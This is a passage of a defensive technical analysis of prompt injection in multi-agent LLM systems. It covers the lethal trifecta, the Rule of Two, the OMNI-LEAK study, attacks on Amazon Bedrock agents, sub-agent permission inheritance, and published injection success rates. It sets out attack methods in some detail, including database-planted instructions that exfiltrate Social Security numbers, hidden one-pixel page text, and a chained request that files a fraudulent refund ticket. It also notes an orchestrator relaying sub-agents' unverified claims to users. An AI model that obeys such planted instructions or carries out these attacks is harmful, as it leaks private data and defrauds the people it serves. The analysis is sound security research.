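Adding a second web reader with the same tools doesn't change any agent's reachable authority, though it may open more pages that an attacker can write to. But adding a sub-agent that can pay invoices adds payment to the reachable authority of all six existing agents, including the web reader.

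Reachable authority describes the worst case without estimating how likely it is. Each arrow leads to a model that may ignore or refuse injected instructions, and a report in a fixed format gives an attacker less influence than free text. Only experiments can show how often an attack gets past every model on its path.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Two popular rules are meant to help developers identify which permissions are dangerous together. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, find the data the attacker wants and send it out. External communication is hard to rule out, because a tool can leak data by requesting a web address, loading an image or offering the user a link to click.

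Willison gives the example of a connector for GitHub, the code-hosting site, that had all three properties by itself. It could read public issues, which anyone can file, read private repositories, and create pull requests (proposed code changes) that exposed the private data. He notes that vendors have usually fixed such leaks by blocking the route by which data leaves, but they can't do that for users who combine tools themselves. He also distrusts filters advertised as catching 95% of attacks, since an attacker can keep rewording an attack until it gets through.

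Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally

Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it includes changing state. An agent that deletes files or approves an order has this property even if no data leaves the company, so the rule covers sabotage and fraud as well as theft.

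Meta gives the example of an email assistant that breaks the rule if it can read spam, search the inbox and send mail. The developer can remove A by letting it read mail only from trusted senders, B by running it without real data, or C by having a person approve each draft or by restricting it to trusted recipients. An agent that needs all three in one session should be supervised, through human approval or another reliable check. An agent may also change configuration partway through a session. For instance, it could browse the web first and then gain access to internal systems, provided that it permanently loses the ability to communicate. Meta says the aim is to stop an attack from completing the chain A → B → C, and warns that a design that follows the rule can still fail if a user approves actions without reading the requests.

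### Three properties, three agents

A multi-agent system seems to offer an easy way to comply with Meta's limit. The web reader gets the untrusted content, the database agent gets the private data and the messenger sends the email. Individually, the supplier assistant's sub-agents mostly pass. The mailbox reader has A and B but can't send anything. The web reader has A and C, because it can request any address. The code runner passes only if the orchestrator never gives it a supplier's file and company data together. Meta's wording also seems to allow the split, because the limit applies within a session, a new session means a fresh context window, and an ordinary sub-agent starts with a fresh one.

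The split fails once the agents exchange messages. The orchestrator reads a report based on a stranger's page, receives contract prices from the database agent and can tell the messenger what to send. It therefore has all three properties without having a web, database or email tool. A fresh context window helps only while the attacker's text stays out of it, and that text can enter through a report or a brief. An attack can still go from A to B to C, though it passes through more contexts. The split assistant therefore does not comply, judged by Meta's stated aim.

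Willison's rule leads to the same result if one applies it to the whole system, as he does in *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* (Willison, 2025), where he warns about any "LLM-based system" with the three properties. One case collected there is an attack that the security firm PromptArmor demonstrated on Antigravity, Google's programming environment. A web page disguised as an integration guide, with its instructions in one-pixel type, led the agent to gather credentials and code from the user's workspace. The agent then had a browser sub-agent send the material out by visiting a malicious site, so dividing the work between them did not stop the theft.

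### OMNI-LEAK

In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) measured how often an attack completes the whole chain. They built an orchestrator with two sub-agents. An SQL agent turned questions into database queries and answered in ordinary language, and a notification agent wrote and sent emails. Neither sub-agent knew the other existed. In principle, that should limit the damage from a compromised sub-agent, since it doesn't know what else the system can do.

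The database held employee records in two tables. Anyone could query the public table, which listed departments, but only privileged users could access the private one, which contained Social Security numbers. When an unprivileged user ran the system, the SQL agent could not read the private table or learn that it existed. The attacker was unprivileged, so neither asking the agent for the numbers nor jailbreaking it would work. Naik and colleagues point out that an earlier study of attacks on SQL agents had no such access control.

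The attacker instead places an instruction in the department-name field of the public table. Later, a privileged user asks an ordinary question, such as where an employee works, and the SQL agent retrieves the altered record. The SQL agent now has the privileged user's access. It follows the instruction, fetches the Social Security numbers, and returns them in a report with a request to send them to an outside address. The orchestrator passes the numbers and the address to the notification agent, which sends the email.

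The access control worked as designed, because the user was privileged. Like the operating system at Tymshare, it checked whether the deputy had authority but could not check for whom the deputy was acting. The SQL agent had no information about the notification agent, but this did not prevent the attack, because the orchestrator could identify the agent that sent email. The report only needed to include a request to send the data out.

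Naik and colleagues assumed, rather than tested, that an attacker could get text into the table. They suggest the attacker could be a junior employee with write access, or a customer whose complaint goes into a database automatically. Outsiders cannot add text to the records that the supplier assistant's database agent reads as long as staff enter every record, but a web form for new suppliers would let them.

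The team wrote ten attacks that presented the theft as a step the agent had to finish first, cited company policy, demanded a fixed output format, or combined all of these. Each attack had one version for an attacker who knew the private table's structure and one for an attacker who didn't. The team ran both versions ten times with each combination of five ordinary questions and three database sizes, for 3,000 runs per model. All the agents in a run used the same model. A run counted as a success only if the correct numbers reached the correct address.

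The results give the average number of user queries per successful leak, so a lower number is worse. Each cell lists the values for the small, medium and large databases, in that order.

| Model | Attacker knows the private table | Attacker does not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6 / 4 / 6 | 7 / 7 / 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17 / 17 / 9 | 18 / 20 / 14 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23 / 17 / 18 | 42 / 34 / 56 |
| o4-mini | 500 / none / none | none / none / none |
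| Claude Sonnet 4 | none / none / none | none / none / none |

The attack leaked Social Security numbers in roughly 11–25% of runs with GPT-4.1 mini, 5–11% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2–6% with GPT-4.1. It succeeded once in 3,000 runs with o4-mini and never with Claude Sonnet 4. Hiding the structure of the private table made the attack harder but prevented it only for o4-mini. Database size had no consistent effect on the success rate, but a successful attack took every Social Security number in the table, up to 100.

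These averages include attacks that rarely worked. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combined attack needed only eight queries per leak at every database size, even when the attacker didn't know the private table. The team did not revise its fixed set of attacks against the models that resisted, so the two strong results provide little evidence of how those models would handle an adaptive attacker. All five models were designed in 2025 or earlier, and later ones may behave differently.

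Failed attacks still made the assistant less accurate on ordinary questions. With the large database and an attacker who knew the private table, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 62.2% of them correctly, compared with 100% without an attack. A company might notice that its assistant had become unreliable but perhaps not know why.

Claude Sonnet 4's clean record held only when the attack had to send the data out by email. The team also tested systems without a notification agent, where the attacker tried to get the private data copied into the public table so he could read it. An attacker who knew the private table succeeded against Claude about once every 9 to 15 queries, whether the SQL agent worked alone or with an orchestrator. The attacks were otherwise almost identical, but Claude's SQL agent could mistake the planted text for a genuine obstacle in the copying version, while it often recognised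 the same kind of text as malicious and ignored it in the email version. Naik and colleagues suspect that training against phishing had taught the model to distrust requests involving email addresses, but they did not test this.

The copying result is a good argument for Meta's broader third property. An SQL agent with no email or web access can still write to a table that the attacker can read, but a developer who followed Willison's list literally might conclude that the agent cannot communicate externally.

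Another test combined the most robust model, Claude Sonnet 4, with the most vulnerable, GPT-4.1 mini. When Claude directed sub-agents running on GPT-4.1 mini, an attacker who didn't know the private table needed 6, 6 and 9 queries per leak, about the same as when GPT-4.1 mini filled every role. The SQL agent had paraphrased the planted instruction, so Claude received what looked like a request from another agent and had no malicious text to recognise. With the models reversed, the attacker never succeeded. The test covered only one pair of models, but it suggests using the more robust model for the agent that reads untrusted content if one can't afford it for every agent.

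Naik and colleagues also varied the number of agents. Adding an orchestrator above a lone SQL agent made GPT-4.1 much easier to attack when the attacker did not know the private table. The number of queries per leak fell from 167, 250 and 167 to 42, 46 and 63. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the number stayed level or rose, from 23, 30 and 39 to 24, 41 and 62. Adding a report writer and a calendar agent to the main system left GPT-4.1 about as vulnerable as before but made Gemini harder to attack. Gemini's queries per leak rose from 18, 20 and 14 to 46, 42 and 33. Neither new agent gave the attacker anything he needed, since he could already get instructions into the system and data out of it.

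Even a low success rate may be too high. Naik and colleagues estimate that a rate of one in 500 queries could expose a company of 100 people within five days. This assumes that all 100 are privileged users and that each makes one query a day, which retrieves the altered record. The chance of at least one leak in 500 queries is then 1 − (1 − 1/500)^500, or about 63%.

### Tests on Amazon Bedrock

A commercial platform can add safeguards that the OMNI-LEAK system lacked. In April 2026, Unit 42's *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents* described attacks on applications built with Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for creating and connecting agents. Unit 42 is the research group of Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection for such systems.

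Bedrock offers two ways to organise a group of agents. In the first, a supervisor handles every request and delegates parts of it. The second adds a router that sends simple requests straight to a sub-agent and complicated ones to the supervisor. Unit 42 tested a sample application from Amazon with a supervisor and three sub-agents, which forecast energy use, advise on solar panels and manage peak demand. All the agents ran on Amazon's Nova Premier model. The attacker was a legitimate user typing into the chat window, so the injections were direct.

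The researchers worked in four stages. They first sent a message that produced different replies depending on whether a router or the supervisor handled it. Then they asked in general terms what the sub-agents could do, which got around an instruction not to name them. They used the answers to write requests that the system would deliver to a chosen sub-agent, and told the supervisor to pass the text on unchanged. Finally, they had that agent carry out the request. The solar and peak-demand agents revealed paraphrased instructions and details of their tools. The solar agent also filed a support ticket requesting a refund and free credits for the attacker, using a tool that its developers had meant for panel faults the agent couldn't fix.

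The user had direct access only to the chat window, but through the supervisor he could use a ticketing tool two steps away. The application was a demonstration, and Unit 42 reported no success rates and found no flaw in Bedrock itself.

The researchers had not enabled Bedrock's two relevant safeguards: a pre-processing step that classifies a request before any agent handles it, and Guardrails, a filter for inputs and outputs. When they turned on the Guardrail for prompt attacks, it stopped every attack in the study. Amazon's security team confirmed that both safeguards block these attacks when developers configure them properly. These results are a good reason to turn the safeguards on, but they are weaker evidence that the safeguards would stop an attack such as OMNI-LEAK. Unit 42's attacks all came through the chat window, where a filter is easy to place, and the researchers did not report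 trying to rewrite them to get past the Guardrail. An instruction in a database record enters the system through a sub-agent's query and reaches the orchestrator in that sub-agent's report.

Platform permissions can also create delegation paths that the developer never designed. According to SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’*, Unit 42 found that the starter kit for AgentCore, a related Amazon service, automatically creates roles that cover the whole customer account. These roles let any agent call every other agent and read and alter its memory. Two assistants are then within each other's reachable authority even if they were designed to exchange no messages. Amazon responded that these roles "should never be used in a production system".

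### What a sub-agent inherits

A sub-agent can also receive excessive permissions because a developer left a setting blank. In Claude's Agent SDK, a sub-agent without a tool list gets every tool available to sub-agents. If the developer forgot the web reader's tool list and the orchestrator could also search mail, query the database and send messages, the web reader could probably do all of that itself. Its reachable authority would be the same as before, but the attacker would have to deceive only the web reader instead of also getting a request past the orchestrator.

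According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the current guide for Claude Code, sub-agents inherit the main conversation's built-in tools and its MCP tools, which connect the agent to outside services through the Model Context Protocol. Claude Code then applies two filters. One removes a few tools from every sub-agent, such as the tool for asking the user a question. The other reduces the built-in tools available to sub-agents that run in the background, as they do by default. As Anthropic describes them, neither filter is aimed at connections to mailboxes or company databases, which often come through MCP.

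A fork skips both filters and gets exactly the parent's tools and a copy of the parent's conversation. If that conversation contains private data and the parent can send email, a fork that opens a web page has all three of Meta's properties. If Claude starts a sub-agent without naming a type, it gets a general-purpose agent with every tool available to sub-agents.

Least privilege, the rule that each component gets only the permissions its task needs, requires an explicit list of the tools each sub-agent may use. An attacker can't persuade a sub-agent to use a tool that isn't on its list, and no permission prompt appears that a tired user might approve.

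Approval settings follow separate rules. Claude Code's built-in sub-agents inherit the parent conversation's permission rules. According to *Agents Overview*, an unofficial copy of Anthropic's documentation from May 2026, a sub-agent can't use a stricter mode when its parent skips permission prompts or accepts file edits automatically. For security reasons, Claude Code also ignores any permission mode set in a plugin's sub-agent, so a downloaded agent can't loosen its own approval requirements.

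The SDK also checks a sub-agent's final message before the parent reads it. Claude Code looks for text that imitates the software's control tags or the start of a new conversation turn, and disables it. It flags mentions of permission settings but leaves them as written. Anthropic states that the scan never removes or rewords the sub-agent's text. The scan makes it harder for a report to pass as a message from the software, but an ordinary request to run a price viewer would still reach the parent unchanged.

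Codex poses a different risk, because the parent's settings can override a sub-agent's restrictions. By default, sub-agents inherit the parent's sandbox policy, which limits what their commands can access or change. A developer can write a file for a custom sub-agent that restricts it to reading. However, according to a June 2026 copy of OpenAI's Codex documentation, Codex reapplies the parent's live settings whenever it starts a sub-agent, even if the sub-agent's file sets different defaults. These settings include permission changes that the user made during the session and the `--yolo` option, which turns off both approvals and the sandbox. A July copy of the documentation for a third-party Codex SDK describes the same behavior.

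A developer could define a code reviewer as read-only, test it and find that it can't change a file. If a user later starts Codex with `--yolo`, the reviewer starts with the user's setting instead of the developer's, even though its definition still describes it as read-only. To know what a sub-agent can do in a particular run, you have to check the parent's live settings as well as the sub-agent's definition.

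## How common injections are and how often they succeed

The risk to an agent depends on how much of the text it reads is hostile and how often that text works. Researchers measure the two separately. Explicit injections are rare on the public web, and most are crude. Tests of how often injections succeed use much stronger attacks than those, and success rates range from 0% to 100%, depending on the model, the task and the number of attempts.

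### Injections on the public web

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. The search covered 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, separate sites). More than half of the 27,860 matches were harmless, for example tutorials about prompt injection. The remaining 12,075 were real injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000.

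The team found more examples through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, bringing the total to 15,387. The table shows the aims of these injections, and some have more than one.

| Aim | Injections | Typical request to the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the system | 8,894 | Return random numbers or endless text |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | Do not reuse this profile or train on this text |
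| Identify AI bots | 3,096 | Include a particular word in the reply |
| Unclear | 2,632 | Drop the current task and do something else |
| Manipulate reputation | 1,521 | Recommend this product or give only praise |
| Steal data | 13 | Reveal the system prompt or other secrets |

Site operators placed 78.4% of the injections on their own sites. The main targets are crawlers that collect content without permission, and most of the people who write the injections are not trying to steal anything. The 1,521 attempts to manipulate reputation are a greater risk to the supplier assistant, since a supplier gains if the web reader reports that its firm is the best. Defensive injections could also spoil the comparison if the web reader obeys an instruction to return random numbers and includes them in its report.

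About half of the injections are in HTTP headers, which are fields that a server sends along with a page. Browsers don't display them, and a web reader that receives only the page's text doesn't receive them. Many other injections are in the page itself, hidden in tiny or colourless type or behind another element. Injections also last, since 65.8% of the Internet Archive's copies of these pages from a year earlier already contained one.

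In April 2026, Google published a similar search of Common Crawl. Its researchers looked for known phrases, used Gemini to judge whether each passage was out of place on its page, and checked the results by hand. They found pranks, attempts to influence search results and efforts to repel AI agents, including one that lures the agent to a page of text that never finishes loading. A few injections tried to steal data. Others told the agent to delete the user's files, but Google thought these were unlikely to work because they were so simple. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not give the underlying counts, so the increase could be many pages or only a handful.

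Both searches give a lower bound on how common injections are. They depend on familiar phrases, so they miss the plausible business messages that OpenAI considers the most effective attacks. They also miss pages behind a login and sites that show an injection only to AI agents. Neither covers email, which is how an outsider would reach the mailbox reader.

The web-wide average is also a poor estimate for any particular agent. For example, the supplier assistant's web reader opens pages whose owners stand to gain from what it reports. Khodayari and colleagues found higher injection rates on shopping and job-listing sites, even among fairly popular ones. A company could get a better estimate by searching for injections in the pages and emails its own agents have already read.

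### How well ordinary injections work

Khodayari and colleagues also tested a sample of 100 of the injections they had found. They asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained these injections. Each model received each page in four formats: plain text, HTML, the server's raw response with its headers, and a structured snapshot of the page in a browser. This made 5,200 runs.

The models followed the injection in 3.9% of the plain-text runs, 1.1% of the HTML and snapshot runs, and 0.2% of the raw-response runs. Small open models did so in 8.0% of their plain-text runs, while the closed commercial models followed an injection in 5 of their 800 runs. The team thinks plain text does worst because it removes the tags and styling that would show the model that a passage was hidden from human readers. Developers often strip pages down to text to save tokens, and this result is a reason to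 remove hidden passages first.

HTML and raw responses are long inputs, and their rates are low partly because errors ended 20.3% of the HTML runs and 25.8% of the raw-response runs. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection and obeyed it anyway. The test measured only whether a summary changed, so it doesn't show how often the same text would lead an agent to use a tool.

### What the developers' percentages count

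Developers test their models against much stronger attacks and publish the results in system cards, documents released alongside a model. The percentages often aren't comparable.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) includes a benchmark that the security firm Gray Swan built with the British and American governments' AI testing bodies and several developers. People competed to find attacks in 28 scenarios, and an attack succeeded if it caused irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, destroying files or making an unintended payment. The benchmark uses 1,130 of their attacks, chosen because they worked across several models.

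An attacker had a 0.2% chance of succeeding against Anthropic's Opus 5 with one attempt and a 2.0% chance within 15. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%. Within 15 attempts, the chance was 30.4% against GPT-5.6 Terra, 43.9% against GPT-5.6 Luna and 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards, while the other companies' models ran on their public services, which may include some. Any such safeguards would favour Anthropic's rivals, but Anthropic published this comparison of its own product with theirs.

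In OpenAI's internal test of the same three models, indirect attacks succeeded in 3.77% of attempts against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Luna was the most resistant of the three in this test but the least resistant on Gray Swan's benchmark.

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the share of indirect attacks the model resists rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the attack success rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21% per attempt. This is close to Opus 5's 0.2%, but the attacks and scenarios were different. OpenAI doesn't say in its description of the test whether production safeguards were on.

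Astra may also do worse against an unfamiliar attacker, because OpenAI generates the test attacks with GPT-Red, an automated attacker, and trains Astra with the same approach. In its jailbreak tests, OpenAI took half of one set of prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training, but it doesn't describe such a split for the injection test.

### The same model on different surfaces

The surface is the kind of environment in which the agent encounters the attack, such as a code repository, a web browser or a desktop that it operates with a mouse and keyboard. Anthropic tested Opus 5 and three other Claude models on each of these surfaces. The table gives the results for models that reasoned before acting. The first figure in each cell is the share of attempts that succeeded, and the second is the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

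| Surface | Model | Safeguards off | Safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (40 scenarios, 200 attempts each) | Opus 5 | 0.56%, 13 | 0.18%, 4 |
| | Opus 4.8 | 7.03%, 23 | 2.09%, 15 |
| | Sonnet 5 | 0.31%, 7 | 0.09%, 5 |
| | Mythos 5 | 0.45%, 8 | 0.41%, 11 |
| Desktop (14 scenarios, 200 attempts each) | Opus 5 | 0.54%, 1 | 0.25%, 1 |
| | Opus 4.8 | 7.14%, 7 | 5.11%, 8 |
| | Sonnet 5 | 2.25%, 4 | 1.46%, 4 |
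| | Mythos 5 | 0.82%, 4 | 0.46%, 3 |
| Browser (129 scenarios, 10 attempts each) | Opus 5 | 3.70%, 11 | 0%, 0 |
| | Opus 4.8 | 31.5%, 81 | 0.08%, 1 |
| | Sonnet 5 | 0.93%, 9 | 0%, 0 |
| | Mythos 5 | 29.7%, 71 | 0%, 0 |

The success rate of injections can look very different when measured per attempt rather than per scenario. In Opus 5's coding result, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but a persistent attacker got through in 13 of 40 scenarios, almost a third.

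No model was the safest on every surface. Almost none of the coding attacks succeeded against Mythos 5, but 29.7% of the browser attacks did. Sonnet 5 was the most robust of the four in coding and in the browser, but not on the desktop. Having Opus 4.8 reason first cut the attack success rate from 17.44% to 7.03% in coding but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser. Some of these differences come from the tests, because each surface had its own scenarios and attacks. They are still large enough that a developer shouldn't assume a sub-agent that is safe with code will be safe with web pages.

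The tests also used different safeguards. In the coding and desktop tests, Anthropic used probes that inspect each tool result before the model acts on it. In the browser test it used "auto mode", which adds a classifier that can block a dangerous tool call, so an attack has to get past both checks. The probes made only a modest difference to Opus 4.8 on the desktop, while auto mode stopped almost every browser attack.

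The lack of successful injections in 129 scenarios does not establish that the problem is solved for browser agents, although The Decoder's headline after these results, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, suggested that it might be. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate could be as high as about 2.3% at the 95% confidence level. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, takes the more cautious view that this kind of problem can't be solved once and then left alone.

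Earlier models varied even more between surfaces. SuperAlign's summary of Anthropic's February *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives an attack success rate of 0% in a coding test after 200 attempts, with or without safeguards. On a desktop without safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time at the first attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was still 57.1%. If Anthropic used 14 desktop scenarios then, as it did in July, the last two percentages correspond to 11 and 8 scenarios, and each scenario accounts for about seven percentage points.

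A sub-agent may also face attacks on surfaces that none of these tests include. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*, a leaderboard page from May 2026, lists overall attack success rates from 10.7% for Opus 4.6 to 29.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Group chat (n=15)* lists a 100% success rate against all five models. Fifteen cases on a leaderboard are weak evidence, but they suggest that an average can hide a surface on which every model fails.

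### Why fixed attacks understate the risk

Benchmarks with a fixed set of attacks tend to become easier over time because developers train their models to resist similar attacks. Anthropic stopped using an older Gray Swan benchmark because its models had scored at or near the best possible for several releases. On the replacement, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded within 15 attempts 5.5% of the time. OpenAI also dropped two injection tests that its recent models had saturated.

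In coding tests, no attacks succeeded against Opus 4.6 in February, but 7.03% of attempts succeeded against the later Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's July test. The increase is more likely due to a better attacker or harder scenarios than to a weaker model. If so, the February result depended as much on the test as on the model.

Attacks also tend to work best on the model used to develop them. Anthropic warns that Gemini 3.1 Pro's result on the new Gray Swan benchmark isn't comparable with the others because competitors developed the attacks directly against that model. Opus 5 faced the same attacks, but competitors hadn't developed them against it.

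Anthropic warns that fixed datasets can give a false sense of security, citing *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper on adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues. Anthropic's own tests are adaptive to different degrees. For coding and the desktop, it uses Shade, a Gray Swan tool that improves its attacks through search, reinforcement learning and human advice. Shade refined its desktop attacks on the test scenarios themselves. It refined its coding attacks on the scenarios with earlier models, and the resulting attacks were then used on Opus 5. An attacker who refined attacks against Opus 5 from the start might do better. Anthropic usually also pays outsiders to attack its latest model in a live bug bounty, but the one for Opus 5 wasn't ready when the card came out.

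Anthropic argues that these tests are harsher than reality in one respect, because real attackers usually don't know the system's details and each additional attempt makes it more likely that someone will notice. This argument is fair for the supplier assistant, whose instructions and tools the dishonest supplier can't see. It is weaker for a product on general sale, because an attacker can buy a copy and practise on it in private before targeting a victim.

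Repeated attempts help attackers, but less than they would if each attempt were independent. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Independent attempts would have succeeded about 38% of the time with ten and 99% with 100. Some scenarios are probably easy to attack while others resist almost every attempt, so repeating an attack that has failed many times gains little. A new kind of attack, which a fixed set can't supply, may gain much more. Estimates of how risk grows with the number of agents need to account for this pattern.

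### Rates for one agent and rates for a system

The developers' figures mostly describe a model that reads the hostile text itself. In a system with sub-agents, the orchestrator often reads only another model's report of that text. Anthropic's May 2026 card for Opus 4.8 groups its injection tests under tool use, coding, computer use and browsing, along with a bug bounty. Its multi-agent tests are in the chapter on capabilities and measure how well groups of agents perform.

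Anthropic acknowledges this gap in the Opus 5 card. It asked another of its models, Mythos 5, to compare a draft of the alignment chapter with internal records. The resulting review criticised the draft for not discussing how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other agents. Internal reports and early measurements suggested that Opus 5 could pass on sub-agents' claims to users without verifying them. Anthropic considered the review broadly reasonable and plans to analyse multi-agent settings.

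A low injection success rate for the orchestrator's model may reveal little about how it handles reports from sub-agents. OMNI-LEAK found this in experiments where Claude Sonnet 4 directed weaker sub-agents.

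## What changes when sub-agents are added

A designer can't tell from a single agent's attack success rate whether twenty agents reading untrusted content are more dangerous than one. The argument for a low cap on sub-agents is that twenty are more dangerous, because an attacker can compromise any of them and a compromised agent can influence the rest of the system. On this view, each additional agent that reads untrusted content adds risk, so a developer should permit only a few.

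Both premises hold for many systems, but the conclusion follows only if adding agents also increases the total amount they read. If twenty agents divide up the pages that one agent would have read, the attacker gets no extra chances.

### The chance of at least one compromise

Suppose a system reads n items of untrusted content during a task. A share q of the items is hostile, and a hostile item compromises the agent that reads it with probability p. Each item then causes a compromise with probability qp. If the items succeed or fail independently, all n fail with probability (1 − qp)^n, and the chance of at least one compromise is

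1 − (1 − qp)^n

For illustration, let q be 1%, p 0.2% and n 1,000. This p is close to the lowest per-attempt rates that developers have recently published. This q is far above the average for the public web, to allow for pages whose owners gain from misleading the agent. The chance of at least one compromise is then 1 − 0.99998^1,000, or about 2%.

Twenty agents that each read 50 items face the same total risk as one agent that reads all 1,000. Each of the twenty has about a 0.1% chance of being compromised, and the chance that all of them avoid compromise is (0.99998^50)^20, which equals 0.99998^1,000. The formula doesn't include the number of agents. When nqp is small, the risk is close to nqp, so doubling the number of items read roughly doubles the risk.

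In practice, p varies from item to item. *Where You Inject Matters* (2026) found that success rates differed substantially depending on where an agent met the injection, but varied little with reading order. The finding on order, from 1,440 tests of 24 reading orders, suggests that moving an item from one agent's list to another's needn't change p much. However, attacks worked better when the user's task was shorter, so dividing a long job into short ones might raise p even if the total reading stays the same.

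### What the attacker gains from a compromise

The two arrangements differ more in what happens after a compromise. A single agent that reads all 1,000 items also has access to every tool and everything it has read so far. If the hostile item comes at a random point in the list, the attacker can distort the handling of about 500 later items on average. A sub-agent that reads 50 items exposes at most the other 49 and its own tools. To reach other tools or data, the attacker has to influence the orchestrator through the sub-agent's report.

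Let r be the chance that a compromised reader leads the system to carry out the attacker's goal. The chance of harm is then 1 − (1 − qpr)^n, or roughly nqpr. For a single agent with all the tools, r is close to 1. Splitting the work reduces the risk only if it lowers r by a larger factor than it raises np. For example, a team that reads twice as much, with readers five times as likely to be compromised, is safer than the single agent only if its r is below 10%.

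### How adding agents can raise the risk

Running sub-agents in parallel saves time, so a developer may let the system read more. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) collects figures Moonshot AI has reported for its Kimi models. Kimi K2.5 could run up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 coordinated steps, and K2.6 raised this to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps. Zhang treats these as company claims that have not been independently verified. If every step read one untrusted item, the illustrative values of q and p would give a 3% chance of compromise for K2.5 and 7.7% for K2.6. Tripling K2.5's sub-agents without adding steps would leave its chance at 3%. The real exposure would be lower for both models because many steps read nothing from outside.

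Duplicated work, as in Anthropic's early research system, also raises n, because a hostile page that fails to inject one agent may succeed when a second agent opens it. An agent can also pass on an item without any agent opening it again. *When Child Inherits* (2026) models systems in which new sub-agents inherit the memory of the agent that starts them. If that memory contains an injection, every new sub-agent reads it. The same happens when a fork copies its parent's whole conversation, but a sub-agent that starts with only a brief avoids the problem unless the brief repeats the injection.

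Designers often give the reading to a cheaper model, which can raise p a great deal. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* measured this with 180 questions about fictional events and a store of files containing the answers. The experimenters added forged records but left the genuine ones in place. A careful reader could notice that each forgery was older than the record it claimed to correct and lacked a line that every genuine record had. A run counted as a failure if the system answered correctly without the forgery but gave the attacker's answer with it.

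In Claude Code, Opus 5 directed sub-agents running on Haiku 4.5. In Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol directed GPT-5.6 Terra. The team also wrote its own small test program. Each cell gives the number of failures and the number of runs.

| System and forgery | Orchestrator reads alone | Equally strong sub-agent reads | Weaker sub-agent reads | Weaker model reads alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, note from a supposed archivist | 1 of 180 | 0 of 180 | 20 of 180 | 22 of 180 |
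| Claude Code, five forged documents | 1 of 180 | 0 of 180 | 75 of 180 | 136 of 180 |
| Codex, note from a supposed archivist | 0 of 180 | 1 of 180 | 44 of 180 | 58 of 180 |
| Test program, several documents repeating the falsehood | 0 of 540 | 11 of 540 | 553 of 900 | – |

Delegation caused no errors when the store contained no forgeries. In the two commercial products, adding a sub-agent as strong as the orchestrator made almost no difference. In the test program, adding one led to 11 failures, while the orchestrator alone had none. The researchers treat that as no effect, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, so delegation itself may add a little risk.

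The weaker sub-agents' reports often left out the clues. With the five forged documents, Opus 5 pointed out the missing provenance in all 180 runs when it read the files itself. Haiku 4.5's reports mentioned it in only 96 runs, and Opus 5 still accepted the false answer in 21 of those. Opus 5 also made about half as many rounds of tool calls when it delegated, which suggests that it checked less, but the experiment can't separate the effect of less checking from the effect of the report.

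These forgeries contained false evidence, but the systems resisted explicit instructions addressed to an automated reader wherever the team tested this. The results therefore show how delegation can raise p for deceptive content, similar to the false error message in the download example. They don't show that the same pairs of models would obey more commands.

A new agent also adds risk if it brings a new permission, as a sub-agent that pays invoices would in the supplier assistant.

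### How often a compromised reader influences the system

The forgery experiment also gives a rough idea of r. Dividing the failures with a weaker sub-agent by the failures of the weaker model working alone gives 91%, 55% and 76% for the first three rows of the table. The comparison is imperfect because the weaker model received a different brief when it worked for an orchestrator. Still, the orchestrators corrected only a minority of the errors in each case. In separate simulations, five models that combined other agents' reports repeated a corrupt sub-agent's error in 751 of 757 trials, though they almost never made such errors on their own.

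Adding sub-agents may make a standard attack much less effective. *Don't Trust Your Upstream* (Liang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports that two existing attacks, which succeeded against single agents in 36.7% to 76.7% of attempts, failed every time against three multi-agent frameworks. In one case, a malicious pop-up deceived the agent that browsed the web, but the command never reached an agent that could delete files. The comparison may exaggerate the protection, because an attack on a single agent counted as a success if the agent clicked a pop-up or gave a wrong answer, while an attack on a multi-agent system had to cause a harmful action such as deleting a file.

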